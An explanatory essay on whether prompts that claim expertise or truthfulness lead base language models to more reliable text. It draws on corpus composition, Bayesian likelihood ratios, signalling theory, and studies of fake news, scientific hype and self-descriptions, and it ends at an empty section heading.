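# Do prompts that assert expertise, accuracy or truthfulness select more reliable text?

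## How a prompt selects among kinds of documents

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Users steer it with a prompt, which is the beginning they supply. Many prompts include a quality claim, a statement that a text or its author is expert, accurate or truthful, such as "written by a leading expert", "this is a true account" or "the following answer is accurate". Users hope that the model will then continue the way a reliable document would. Experts do write phrases like these, but so do copywriters, novelists and people who are honestly mistaken. The question is therefore when, if ever, a quality claim in a prompt makes the text that follows it more reliable.

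### What a base model learns

Developers build a language model in phases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first, pre-training, in which the model is given the start of a document (a book, a news article, a forum conversation, some code) and has to predict what comes next. It repeats this across an enormous collection of text, called the pre-training corpus. A model that has only been through this phase is called a base model.

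A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose that people in the corpus follow some opening with "yes" seven times in ten and with "no" three times in ten. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 1 gets an infinite penalty whenever "no" turns up. The average penalty is lowest for a model that gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3, whichever answer is correct.

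Predicting text well can require knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, which nobody can continue well without knowing how to multiply. But training favors knowledge only where it helps predict what people wrote. If thousands of people wrote the same mistake, a good predictor gives that mistake a probability in proportion to how often it appears.

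The contents of the corpus therefore matter a good deal. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full composition of one corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a different corpus, 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text, into 24 formats, using a small classifier trained to imitate the judgements of a much larger language model. Personal blogs make up 22.9% of that corpus, product pages 11.5%, comment sections 8.3%, knowledge articles (neutral pieces from moderated platforms or reputable publishers) 3.6%, academic writing 2.7% and creative writing 1.9%.

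Developers change these shares when they filter. In the same corpus, a filter that keeps pages with high educational value raised the share of knowledge articles to 15.2% and cut product pages to 4.1%. Another filter, which keeps pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of chatbot conversations, cut product pages to 2.8% but nearly tripled creative writing, to 5.4%. Two base models can therefore continue the same prompt differently just because their developers filtered out different pages.

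### One question, four documents

The question "Does sleeping with a sliced onion in your socks cure a cold?" could appear in many kinds of documents, and the text that follows it depends on the kind. The table gives four possibilities, with made-up numbers to show the arithmetic.

| Kind of document | How it might go on | Weight, question alone | Chance that the answer is "yes" | Weight under a textbook heading |
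|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical textbook | "There is no good evidence that it does. Most colds clear up without treatment." | 5% | 2% | 85% |
| Sales page | "Yes! Our onion foot patches draw out toxins while you sleep. Order two boxes and save." | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| Forum thread | "my gran swore by it. did it last winter and was fine in three days" | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Short story | "It cures everything," said her grandmother, and reached for the knife. | 20% | 60% | 5% |

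A base model that has only the question to go on cannot tell which of these documents it is in. Its best prediction is an average over all of them, each weighted by how probable that kind of document is, given the prompt:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{k}P(k\mid\text{prompt})\;P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt},k)$$

Here *k* runs over the kinds of document. With the weights for the question alone, the chance of a "yes" is about 63%. Putting the heading "Chapter 14: Infections of the upper airways" above the question moves the weights to the last column, and the chance falls to about 12%. The model has the same information about onions in both cases. The heading selects among kinds of document by changing which ones the question is likely to have come from.

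The weight of each kind of document depends on how common that kind is in the corpus and how often documents of that kind contain the words of the prompt. Whether the remedy works affects the prediction only through its effect on what people write.

The formula averages probabilities, but a single output usually resembles either a textbook or a sales page, not a blend of the two. In ordinary use, a program draws one token at a time from the model's distribution and adds it to the prompt. If the first few tokens happen to be "Order now", nearly all the weight shifts to the sales page and stays there. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use the same average for conversation, with the speaker's unseen emotions, beliefs and goals in place of *k*. They point out that two runs from the same short description of a person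 will often produce two people with incompatible traits. They don't count this as a model error, because the description fitted both.

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on texts that each began with a code for their source. Given the prompt "A knife" and the code for horror fiction, the model produced a scene with a scream and a spider. With the code for product reviews, it produced "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." They also calculated which sources make a given sentence most probable. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three were the Reddit forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. When they removed the full stop, a forum for simple explanations replaced the conspiracy forum in the top three.

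Keskar and colleagues warn that such a ranking does not measure truth, because competing claims often appear in the same places. They also had to treat all sources as equally likely beforehand, because the real proportions favoured the large sources too heavily. A base model in ordinary use gets no such correction, and its weights still reflect the proportions of the corpus.

An ordinary base model doesn't get the codes either, so it has to infer the kind of document from the text. Training should produce this ability because a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, according to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), so inferring them makes the speaker's next words easier to predict. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie and Liang studied an artificial corpus in which each document follows one hidden concept,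 and proved that a predictor that has to infer this concept will also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

Whether real models infer something like "this is a truthful source" is harder to settle. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that they do. Their example is text about COVID vaccines, where the US Centers for Disease Control and the conspiracy site InfoWars make opposite claims in recognisably different styles. They put questions that invite common misconceptions to Alpaca, a model with some further training in following instructions. A simple classifier could predict whether the answer would be truthful from the model's internal activations on the question alone, before it began to answer. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one figure, was about 65%, only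 modestly better than guessing. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the signal lies in the question's style or in false assumptions built into it.

Their experiment with invented arithmetic is more relevant to quality claims. They trained a small network from scratch on equations by four imaginary authors, using operators that each had a correct and an incorrect meaning. In the first version, two authors were right at least 80% of the time on every operator, and the other two at most 20% of the time. In the second, each author was right about different operators, so there was no group of reliable authors. The classifier could detect that a true answer was coming in the first version, but had more difficulty in the second. If the reliable writers in a corpus have nothing in common that shows in their text, a prompt has no reliable kind of text to select.

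### Conditioning on words

Giving a model part of a text and taking its prediction of the rest is conditioning, in the sense used in probability theory, and a prompter can condition only on text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023), a study of how people might use pure predictors safely, compares the corpus to the view through a camera. The model learned about the world only from what reached the internet and was collected.

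Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example about a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. Someone with a good predictor of the camera's pictures can ask what comes next given that the camera shows the diamond, but not given that the diamond is actually there, because a thief may have put a screen in front of the lens that produces the same picture. They call a condition on what can be seen in the data, rather than on the facts behind it, an observation conditional.

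Putting "by a leading expert" at the top of a document conditions the model on those words, not on the fact that an expert wrote it. The model's prediction then averages over every kind of document in which the words would appear there. These include a review article by an eminent physician, a page selling onion patches "by a leading expert in natural healing", and a novel in which the leading expert turns out to be the poisoner. A longer phrase such as "Really by a leading expert, credentials checked" is still only text, and the documents in which it would appear may be no more reliable.

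This limit matters less when an observation all but guarantees a fact. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, if people dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, then the treasure was almost certainly in the ground yesterday, and a predictor that conditions on the discovery will assign that a high probability. How much a phrase helps a prompter depends on how strongly it is associated with the fact in the corpus.

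### A claim, a label or an instruction

So far, "by a leading expert" has been a line inside a document, put there by the author or publisher. It is a claim like any other in the text. Whoever makes it may or may not be honest, and usually benefits if readers believe it.

The same words can also be a label that someone else attached to the document, such as a librarian's catalogue entry, a fact-checker's rating or the name of the site a page came from. Keskar and colleagues used codes of this sort, including the web address of each page for one part of their corpus. A seller of onion patches can call himself an expert in his own copy, but he had no say in the code the researchers put in front of it. The worth of a label therefore depends on who attached it and how carefully. It is still an observation, and Hubinger and colleagues note that such metadata can be fake or wrong. A label typed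 into a prompt works as a label only if the model was trained on labels in that form and position; otherwise it is another line of text that anyone could have written.

A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer users. Marks and colleagues describe how developers lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want, which includes being helpful and accurate. Typed into a chat model, "You are a leading physician" is an instruction about how to answer rather than a statement about where a document came from. Typed into a pure base model, the same sentence is evidence about the surrounding text, which could be a role-playing game, an exam question or a story in the second person.

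Kang and colleagues hold that after instruction training, a model can no longer be described as a simple average over human authors, while Marks and colleagues think that this training mainly refines one of the many characters the model learned in pre-training. The distinction between base and chat models has also blurred. Ettinger and colleagues trained their chat models from their own base model, but they had already mixed instruction data into a late stage of the base model's training. The base model's training text therefore included requests followed by obedient answers, as one more kind of document.

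What an experiment shows depends on whether the prompt's words served as an instruction or as part of a document. If a researcher tells a chat model that it is an expert and its answers don't improve, the experiment has tested only an instruction. A base model might still write differently when continuing a document with the same words in its byline.

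## When a claim of expertise is evidence of reliability

A byline such as "by a leading expert" shifts a base model's prediction towards the kinds of document in which such bylines occur. Those documents may be more or less reliable than the rest, depending on how often reliable and unreliable documents carry such bylines.

### Counting the pages

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 web pages on some subject are reliable, meaning that their main statements are correct. Suppose also that 4% of the reliable pages and 2% of the unreliable ones contain a claim of expertise, which is 8 reliable pages and 16 unreliable ones. A page picked at random from all 1,000 has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a page picked from the 24 with the claim has a 33% chance. The claim is therefore evidence of reliability, although two thirds of the pages that contain it are unreliable.

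If the two rates were reversed, so that 2% of reliable pages and 4% of unreliable pages contained the claim, then 4 reliable and 32 unreliable pages would have it, and only 11% of the pages with the claim would be reliable. Choosing pages with the same phrase on the same subject would then cut the reader's chance of finding a reliable one nearly in half.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers both cases. It is simplest in terms of odds, the number of reliable pages for each unreliable one:

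$$\frac{P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{unreliable}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{reliable})}{P(\text{unreliable})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{reliable})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{unreliable})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the claim's frequency in reliable documents divided by its frequency in unreliable ones. In the first case the ratio is 2, so odds of 1 to 4 that a document is reliable become 1 to 2. In the second case it is one half, so the same odds become 1 to 8.

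Doctors use the same rule. *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, an overview of the statistics of medical tests, describes a test whose positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 10.3 and whose negative result multiplies them by 0.3. A claim of expertise that doubles the odds that a page is reliable is a poor test by comparison. Its absence is hardly evidence, because 96% of the reliable pages and 98% of the unreliable ones lack it. To raise the share of reliable pages from 20% to 90%, a phrase would need to multiply the odds by 36. If 4% of reliable pages contained the phrase, at most about one in 900 unreliable pages could contain it.

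The formula depends only on how often the claim occurs in reliable and in unreliable text, not on whether the claim is true. A real expert may write a careless page, and an amateur who claims to be an expert may copy out a good textbook.

### A claim that helps in every genre and hurts overall

A single ratio for the whole web can mislead, because genres differ both in how reliable they are and in how often their writers boast. Suppose that half of the 1,000 pages are reference pages and half are promotional, with these invented counts:

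| Genre | Pages with the claim | Reliable among them | Pages without it | Reliable among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 9 (90%) | 490 | 392 (80%) |
| Promotional | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Both together | 110 | 29 (26%) | 890 | 432 (49%) |

Within each genre, pages with the claim are more reliable than pages without it by ten percentage points. When the two genres are combined, pages with the claim are far less reliable, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because 100 of the 110 pages with the claim are promotional. The phrase is weak evidence of a more careful author but strong evidence of an advertisement, and the second effect outweighs the first. The likelihood ratio is 2.2 among reference pages, 1.8 among promotional pages and 0.4 for the two combined.

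A base model given only the phrase is like someone reading the bottom row. If the rest of the prompt has already established the genre, the phrase can no longer suggest an advertisement, and only its smaller, helpful effect remains. But most of the benefit comes from the genre. Limiting the text to reference pages raises the reliable share from 46% to 80%, and the phrase adds another ten points.

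The claim also helps only when the genre is nearly certain. Suppose the rest of the prompt leads the model to assign a 95% probability to a reference page and 5% to a promotional one. Adding the claim then lowers the chance of reliable text from 77% to 66%. Promotional pages contain the claim ten times as often as reference pages, so their share rises from 5% to about a third. If the probability of a reference page is 99%, the claim raises the chance of reliable text from 80% to 84%. With these figures, the break-even point is a little above 98%.

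### Stronger claims can be weaker evidence

Changing "by an expert" to "by the world's foremost expert" in a prompt can select less reliable text. If every writer told the truth, the stronger claim would work better, since fewer people could make it and those who could would know more. On the open web, though, the strongest claims may be more common on unreliable pages. In the earlier mixture, 20% of pages are reliable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "by a physician" occurs on 4% of reliable pages and 2% of unreliable ones, "by a leading physician" on 0.5% of each, and "by the world's foremost physician" on 0.01% of reliable pages and 0.1% of unreliable ones. The phrases are then 2, 1 and 0.1 times as common on reliable pages as on unreliable ones, and the share of reliable pages among those with each phrase is 33%, 20% and about 2%.

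As claims of expertise get stronger, both reliable and unreliable writers use them less, but reliable writers' use falls faster. At most one physician can truthfully be called the foremost in the world, and a careful editor would probably cut the phrase even from that physician's byline. These limits don't apply to unreliable writers, who can invent a grand title as easily as a modest one. The most extreme phrases, such as "by an author with an IQ of 9000", hardly ever appear outside jokes and fiction.

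### Whether the model has learned the connection

These figures describe documents, and they apply to a model's output only if the model learned the same proportions in training, which it may not have. Training rewards only good prediction. Learning the tone of pages with expert bylines helps a model predict every sentence on them, while learning that the pages are accurate helps it predict only scattered facts. A model could therefore learn that an expert byline goes with Latin terms and long sentences without learning that it goes with correct doses.

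Models can learn which sources to trust when the training data consistently distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter base model on facts about famous people, whose names they had replaced with random strings. Some of the training texts stated who a string stood for, and each of these statements began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the second tag never did. For example, if the first tag came before the statement that "xyz" meant Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen".

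They then trained the model on new statements about new people, with the same two tags but no questions and answers. The model learned more from the statements with the first tag, and it later answered questions about those people better. The tags were meaningless strings, so the difference could only come from each tag's track record in the earlier training. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

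Krasheninnikov and colleagues weakened the connection between tag and accuracy by letting the good tag introduce some wrong statements and the bad tag some right ones, and the gap between the tags shrank. When the connection was strong but imperfect, the model absorbed wrong statements with the good tag more than right statements with the bad one, so the tag mattered more than whether a statement agreed with the rest of the training data. However, when tested directly on whom a string stood for, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the good tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why, and the good tag did better when they trained on everything at once.

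This experiment measured how much a model learns from tagged text, not how it continues a prompt with a tag in it. The tags also had a consistent record and nobody stood to gain by forging them, conditions that the web doesn't offer. The good tag influenced the model only because the statements that followed it fitted the rest of the data. For a quality claim in a pretraining corpus to have influence, the statements that follow it would have to fit the rest of the data too, and the meaning of the claim doesn't guarantee that they will.

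### Claims that cost nothing

Economists have studied for decades why good and bad senders might use the same signal at different rates. In their models, the sender knows something the audience doesn't, such as how good the sender's own work is. In the simplest case, called cheap talk, the message is free to send and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows a fact and a receiver whose response to the sender's message affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only a range in which the fact lies. Under some further assumptions, the messages are more informative the more closely the two people's interests agree.

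A simple example shows how coarse the ranges can get. A writer knows the quality of his page, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Readers want their trust to match the quality, while the writer wants 0.1 more trust than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the trust given and the trust it wants. Writers can then send at most two messages that readers interpret differently. Writers whose pages have quality below 0.3 send one, and readers respond with a trust of 0.15, the average for that range. Writers whose pages are above 0.3 send the other, and readers respond with 0.65. A writer whose page is exactly 0.3 wants a trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so he has no preference between the messages. Writers with lower-quality pages prefer the first message, and those with higher-quality pages prefer the second. If the writer wants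 0.25 or more in extra trust, no message carries any information.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes of shared and opposed interests. If sender and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the message reveals everything, but if one's gain is exactly the other's loss, the message gives the receiver no useful information.

"By a leading expert" takes almost no effort to type, so cheap talk is the natural model for it. The theory predicts that such phrases are informative when the writer would lose by misleading the reader, as in the notes one engineer leaves for the next about a machine they both look after. A seller of onion patches wants readers' trust whether or not the patches work. Good and bad sellers therefore have the same reason to include the phrase, and its likelihood ratio among sales pages should be close to 1. Cheap talk alone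 doesn't explain a ratio below 1, which would require some reason for reliable writers to use the phrase less than unreliable ones.

### Claims that cost more to fake

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argues that when people have little incentive to be truthful, a signal is informative only if it costs less for those who have the quality it signals. Otherwise everyone weighs the same costs against the same rewards and makes the same choice.

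In his example, an employer can't directly tell weaker workers, who are worth 1 to it, from stronger workers, who are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a weaker worker *y* in money and effort, and a stronger worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is 1.5, a weaker worker who reaches it ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without education. A stronger worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the stronger workers get the education, and the employer is right to take it as a sign of ability. The same holds for any threshold between 1 and 2, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive. If education were free for both groups, both would get it and the employer would learn nothing from it.

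Even an expensive certificate can fail Spence's condition if everyone pays the same fee or the issuer checks too little. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* examined more than 500,000 leading websites, some of which displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. SiteAdvisor, a website safety rating service whose advisory board included Edelman, rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The odds that a site was trustworthy were therefore about 39 to 1 without the seal and 17.5 to 1 with it, which puts the seal's likelihood ratio below 1.

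In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman blames lax checking, which made the seal most attractive to sites that needed to reassure visitors. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to get the seal and that every successful one first had to make some change to its site, policies or practices. That reply is compatible with his numbers, because if the sites that apply are much worse than average, a company can turn away 12% of them and still certify a group that is worse than average.

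Spence's argument implies that text is more likely to be reliable if it has features that are hard for an ignorant writer to produce, such as a correct derivation, a detailed method or an affiliation that readers can look up. A prompter can type a hospital affiliation as easily as the word "expert". The affiliation can still select more reliable text, because a base model learns how often affiliations accompany reliable text from documents whose writers could not claim them so easily.

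### Experts who gain by not boasting

In Spence's model, better people signal at least as much as worse ones. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) found in *Too cool for school?* that this can reverse when the audience has some other, imperfect information about the sender. In what they call countersignalling, middling people signal and the best people distinguish themselves by not signalling.

Their example is a job interview in which candidates can mention good school grades. Weak candidates are worth 400 to the employer, middling ones 700 and strong ones 900, with equal numbers of weak and strong. Middling and strong candidates all have good grades. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who recommends strong candidates, doesn't recommend weak ones, and recommends middling ones half of the time. Suppose the interviewer assumes that anyone who mentions grades is middling. A middling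 candidate who mentions them gets 700. If he keeps quiet, he has an even chance of being taken for strong or weak, which is worth 650 on average, so he mentions them. A strong candidate gets 900 by keeping quiet, because the boss will recommend him, and only 700 by mentioning his grades. Even if the boss misjudges a quarter of the strong and weak candidates, a strong one can expect 712.5 from keeping quiet, which is still more than 700.

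Feltovich and colleagues also tested the idea with people in a laboratory. They ran two games that differed only in whether the receiver got extra, noisy information about the sender. Play began almost the same in both, but the strongest senders learned to stay quiet much of the time in the game with the extra information, while they almost never stayed quiet in the other.

This can push a likelihood ratio below 1 even if every claim is true, but it depends on the extra information. An interviewer who never hears from the boss should still prefer the candidate who mentions grades, who is worth 700, to the quiet one, who is worth 650 on average. Silence is the better sign only when the boss gives a good recommendation. The example also requires that a weak candidate lose at least 300 by inventing good grades. Nobody loses anything like that by putting "expert" on a web page, so weak writers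 can make the claim along with middling ones.

Harbaugh and To (2018), in *False Modesty*, extended the argument to free claims that only people who meet some standard can make. They found that the weakest of these people gain most from boasting. As a real example, they recorded whether economists with doctorates at 26 state university departments in California used a title such as "Dr." or "Professor". In voicemail greetings, 33 of 121 did at universities without a doctoral program in economics, compared with 6 of 128 at universities with one. On course syllabi, the figures were 29 of 70 and 1 of 124.

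Everybody in that sample had a doctorate, and among them, using a title lowers the odds that the speaker teaches in a doctoral department. A title should still raise the odds that a speaker has a doctorate at all, since many part-time teachers at the other universities had none. Customs also affect what a title indicates. Harbaugh and To note that German professionals traditionally use their full titles, while English professionals are more understated, and English surgeons go from "Dr" back to "Mr" when they join the Royal College of Surgeons. The same phrase can therefore have different likelihood ratios in different languages or professions.

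Their model also predicts that everyone who can boast will do so when the standard is hard to meet or when the audience expects little. A verified claim can therefore become stronger evidence as the standard rises, unlike an unchecked superlative on a web page.

Countersignalling complicates the advice to fix the genre first. The invented reference pages were more reliable with the claim than without it only because the example assumed so. Where a journal or publisher already vouches for its authors, the best of them have the least reason to call themselves experts, so the ratio within that genre could also be below 1. "I'm a cardiologist" should be stronger evidence of reliability on an anonymous forum, where little else distinguishes a cardiologist from a crank, than in a cardiology journal, where most authors could write it.

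## Which documents say that they are expert or true

Writers say that a document is true when they expect readers to doubt it, or when pretending to report real events is part of the entertainment, so a railway timetable carries no such statement. Documents that make claims about their own quality are therefore not a representative sample of all documents, and their reliability depends on who had a reason to make the claim.

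### Fiction presented as fact

Daniel Defoe published *Robinson Crusoe* in April 1719 without his name on it. The title page describes the book as the "Life and Strange Surprizing Adventures" of a mariner from York, "Written by Himself", which presents the invented hero as the author. Defoe also put "Written by Himself" on the sequel, published later that year. *Robinson Crusoe* went through four editions in 1719, although another writer, Charles Gildon, publicly named Defoe as the author in September.

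Such claims are sometimes true. Frederick Douglass's 1845 narrative of his life in slavery is also labelled "Written by Himself", and Douglass did write it. Other material in the book made the claim credible. Two prominent abolitionists who knew him vouched for the book in its opening pages, and he named the people who had owned him, so readers could check his story in a way they could not check Crusoe's. Naming them was a risk, because he had escaped and they could still have reclaimed him.

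The film *Fargo* (1996) opens with a claim that it is a true story with only the names changed, at the request of the survivors. Joel and Ethan Coen made up the plot.

People play a version of the same game every day on r/nosleep, a Reddit forum for horror stories. It has more than 17 million members, according to CrimeReads' *Everything is true here, even if it's not*, whose title is the forum's main rule. Contributors write in the first person, and readers comment as if the events had happened. The Daily Dot reports that the rule began as a way to stop users from debunking one another's stories and later grew into a demand for realism.

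A post there that begins "I swear this happened to me last winter" is almost certainly fiction, written in the plain style an honest witness would use. Without the forum's name, a reader would have little evidence that it was invented. Historians and court reporters rarely write "this really happened", because their readers already assume it. The phrase appears mostly in memoirs, hoaxes and ghost stories, so someone who prompts a base model with it is likely to get some mixture of these.

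### The wording of unreliable news

Publishers of false news also advertise their truthfulness. In *This Just In*, Horne and Adalı (2017) collected political stories from eight sites known for fake news, two of which were named True Pundit and Real News Right Now. A third, abcnews.com.co, imitated the address of the broadcaster ABC. None of their ten trusted sources, which include the BBC, *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal*, has "true" or "real" in its name.

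The differences are less obvious inside the articles. *Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) compared 13,995 articles from trusted news organisations with about 60,000 from seven unreliable sites, three of which published satire, two hoaxes and two propaganda. It counted words from existing lists and divided the average for the unreliable articles by the average for the trusted ones, so a ratio above 1 means that the unreliable articles used more of the listed words.

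| Kind of word | Example | Unreliable articles relative to trusted ones |
|---|---|---|
| Modal adverbs | "inevitably" | 2.63 |
| Strongly subjective words | "brilliant" | 1.51 |
| Hedges | "claims" | 1.19 |
| Superlatives | "most important" | 1.17 |
| Comparatives | "greener" | 0.86 |
| Assertive words | "guaranteed" | 0.84 |
| Words for hearing and speaking | "spoke" | 0.50 |
| Numbers | "7 million" | 0.43 |

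Superlatives come closest to a quality claim such as "leading expert", and they were only slightly more common in the unreliable articles. Even that difference may be partly due to length, because Rashkin and colleagues describe their figures as averages per article, and the unreliable articles were about a third longer. The gap in numbers and reported speech was much larger, with the unreliable articles having less of both. The trusted articles also had more assertive words and fewer hedges, so their writers sounded surer of what had happened while exaggerating less.

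Rashkin and colleagues then trained a simple program to sort articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda by their words and short phrases. The word "truth" was one of its strongest signs of propaganda. "Reportedly" and "confirmed" pointed to satire, which often imitates newsreaders, while places and times such as "washington" and "on monday" pointed to trusted news. The program's F1 score was 91% on articles from sites it had trained on, but 65% on articles from other sites, against 26% for guessing, so it had evidently learned the house style of particular publishers to some extent. Both teams labelled most articles by their source instead of checking each one, so house style and reliability are hard to separate in their results.

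Wording is an even weaker guide to whether a single statement is true. Rashkin and colleagues took 4,366 quotations that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated for truth and trained several models to predict from the wording whether a quotation was on the truer or falser side. The best model scored 0.56 on held-out quotations, compared with 0.39 for always giving the more common answer.

Horne and Adalı compared the use of certainty words, which are about as close as a word count can get to measuring claims of accuracy, in 75 real, 75 fake and 75 satirical stories and in two other collections. Certainty words were not among the features that differed significantly in any collection, in headlines or in the text. The real articles were longer and had more quotations. Fake headlines were longer than real ones and had more capitals and names, as in one that began "BREAKING BOMBSHELL". A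 simple classifier using four headline features told fake from real stories 78% of the time, but fake from satire only 55% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A prompt with a headline in the style of fake news could therefore lead to satire about as easily as to fake news.

### Words of praise in scientific abstracts

Scientists who overclaim usually have the expertise they claim, but exaggerate their results. In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015) searched the titles and abstracts in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, for 25 positive words, including "novel", "robust" and "promising". The share of records containing at least one of these words rose from 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014.

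The words "robust", "novel", "innovative" and "unprecedented" grew fastest, but use of the other words of praise still rose by 540%. If "novel" kept spreading at this pace, it would appear in every record by 2123. The use of 25 neutral words did not increase, and the use of the same words of praise in published books grew by only 46% between 1975 and 2009.

Vinkers and colleagues cannot rule out that science has improved and deserves the praise, but they think it more likely that researchers exaggerate to get published. In 20 journals with high impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal), the share of abstracts with positive words rose from 1.1% to 8.9%. That is about half the level across PubMed, and growth over the last ten years was also slower. Vinkers and colleagues suggest that stricter editors and reviewers may be the reason.

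Later counts used a longer list of 139 promotional adjectives. Millar and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, compiled it from 901,717 abstracts of grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They found at least one of the adjectives in 72% of the abstracts from 1985 and 97% of those from 2020. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, applied the same list to 112,916 abstracts from 18 journals and found that the share rose from 67.0% to 92.5% over the same years.

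These shares are far above 17.5%, largely because the list is so broad. According to *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, it includes only adjectives that an editor could delete or replace with a more neutral word without changing the information in the sentence. Among them are "important", "major" and "significant", the last of which Vinkers and colleagues had classed as neutral.

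When 97% of abstracts contain a promotional adjective, selecting the ones that do can't raise reliability much. Even if every reliable abstract contained one, an abstract with one would be at most 1.03 times as likely to be reliable as the average abstract. Recent counts also partly reflect the word choices of language models, which use words such as "pivotal" especially often. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* estimates that researchers used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts that entered PubMed in 2024.

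Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, analysed 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. About two extra promotional words in an abstract went with 9% more citations a year, after adjusting for journal, year, field and other differences. Stavrova and colleagues also mention a study of psychiatric trials in which 30% of the abstracts contained exaggerated claims compared with the full text.

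The praise might still be deserved. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu and colleagues compared more than 11,000 funded and rejected grant applications and found that such language could raise the odds of funding by over 50%. They cite earlier work in which applications with more promotional language were also more novel and led to papers with more citations, and suggest that the language reflects real innovation. But a novel idea can be wrong, so this is evidence of originality and influence, not reliability.

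The nearest thing to a direct test is *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, 2024), which covers 299 studies, mostly from psychology, that other scientists repeated. Of these, 42% gave the same result the second time. Papers that held up tended to be detailed, complex and confident, so confidence about specifics went with sounder work, as it did in the news articles. Papers that failed were vaguer, and had more positive words and more "clout", a measure of how far the writing conveys status and authority.

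The effect is modest. Given one study that replicated and one that didn't, a model that used only background facts about the paper, its authors and the experiment ranked the one that replicated higher 69.6% of the time. Adding the text of the study raised this to 72.5%. The text improved the prediction in 70% of 10,000 random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Herzenstein and colleagues advise repeating the analysis when more replications are available.

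### People and companies describing themselves

A line such as "medically reviewed by Dr Smith" on a sales page may mean that a doctor checked every sentence, or that a doctor let the seller use their name for a fee. Readers rarely find out which, whereas lenders do find out whether a borrower's description of himself was any guide, because they see whether he repays.

Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia studied loan applications on Prosper.com, a website where members of the public lend to one another. They counted the identity claims that applicants made, such as being trustworthy or hard-working, which lenders could not verify. Applicants who made more of these claims got more funding and were less likely to repay it.

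Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019), in *When Words Sweat*, studied the text of more than 120,000 loan requests on an online lending platform, of which lenders funded 19,446. According to the University of Delaware's *words predict loan payments*, borrowers defaulted on 35% of those loans, and those who defaulted were more likely to have mentioned God, their families or hardship. This pattern could arise without anyone lying, because borrowers in trouble have more need of a stranger's goodwill.

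Companies show the same pattern. Loughran, McDonald and Yun (2009), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, searched for ethics-related words in annual reports filed by American companies between 1994 and 2006. Companies that used these words were more likely to be "sin" stocks (businesses such as tobacco or gambling), to face class action lawsuits and to score badly on measures of corporate governance. Loughran and colleagues conclude that managers who portray their firm as ethical are more likely to be misleading the public. A more innocent explanation is that tobacco companies and firms facing lawsuits have more reason than other companies to mention their codes of ethics. Either way, the word "ethical" has a likelihood ratio below 1 as evidence of good conduct.

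### Claims that somebody checks

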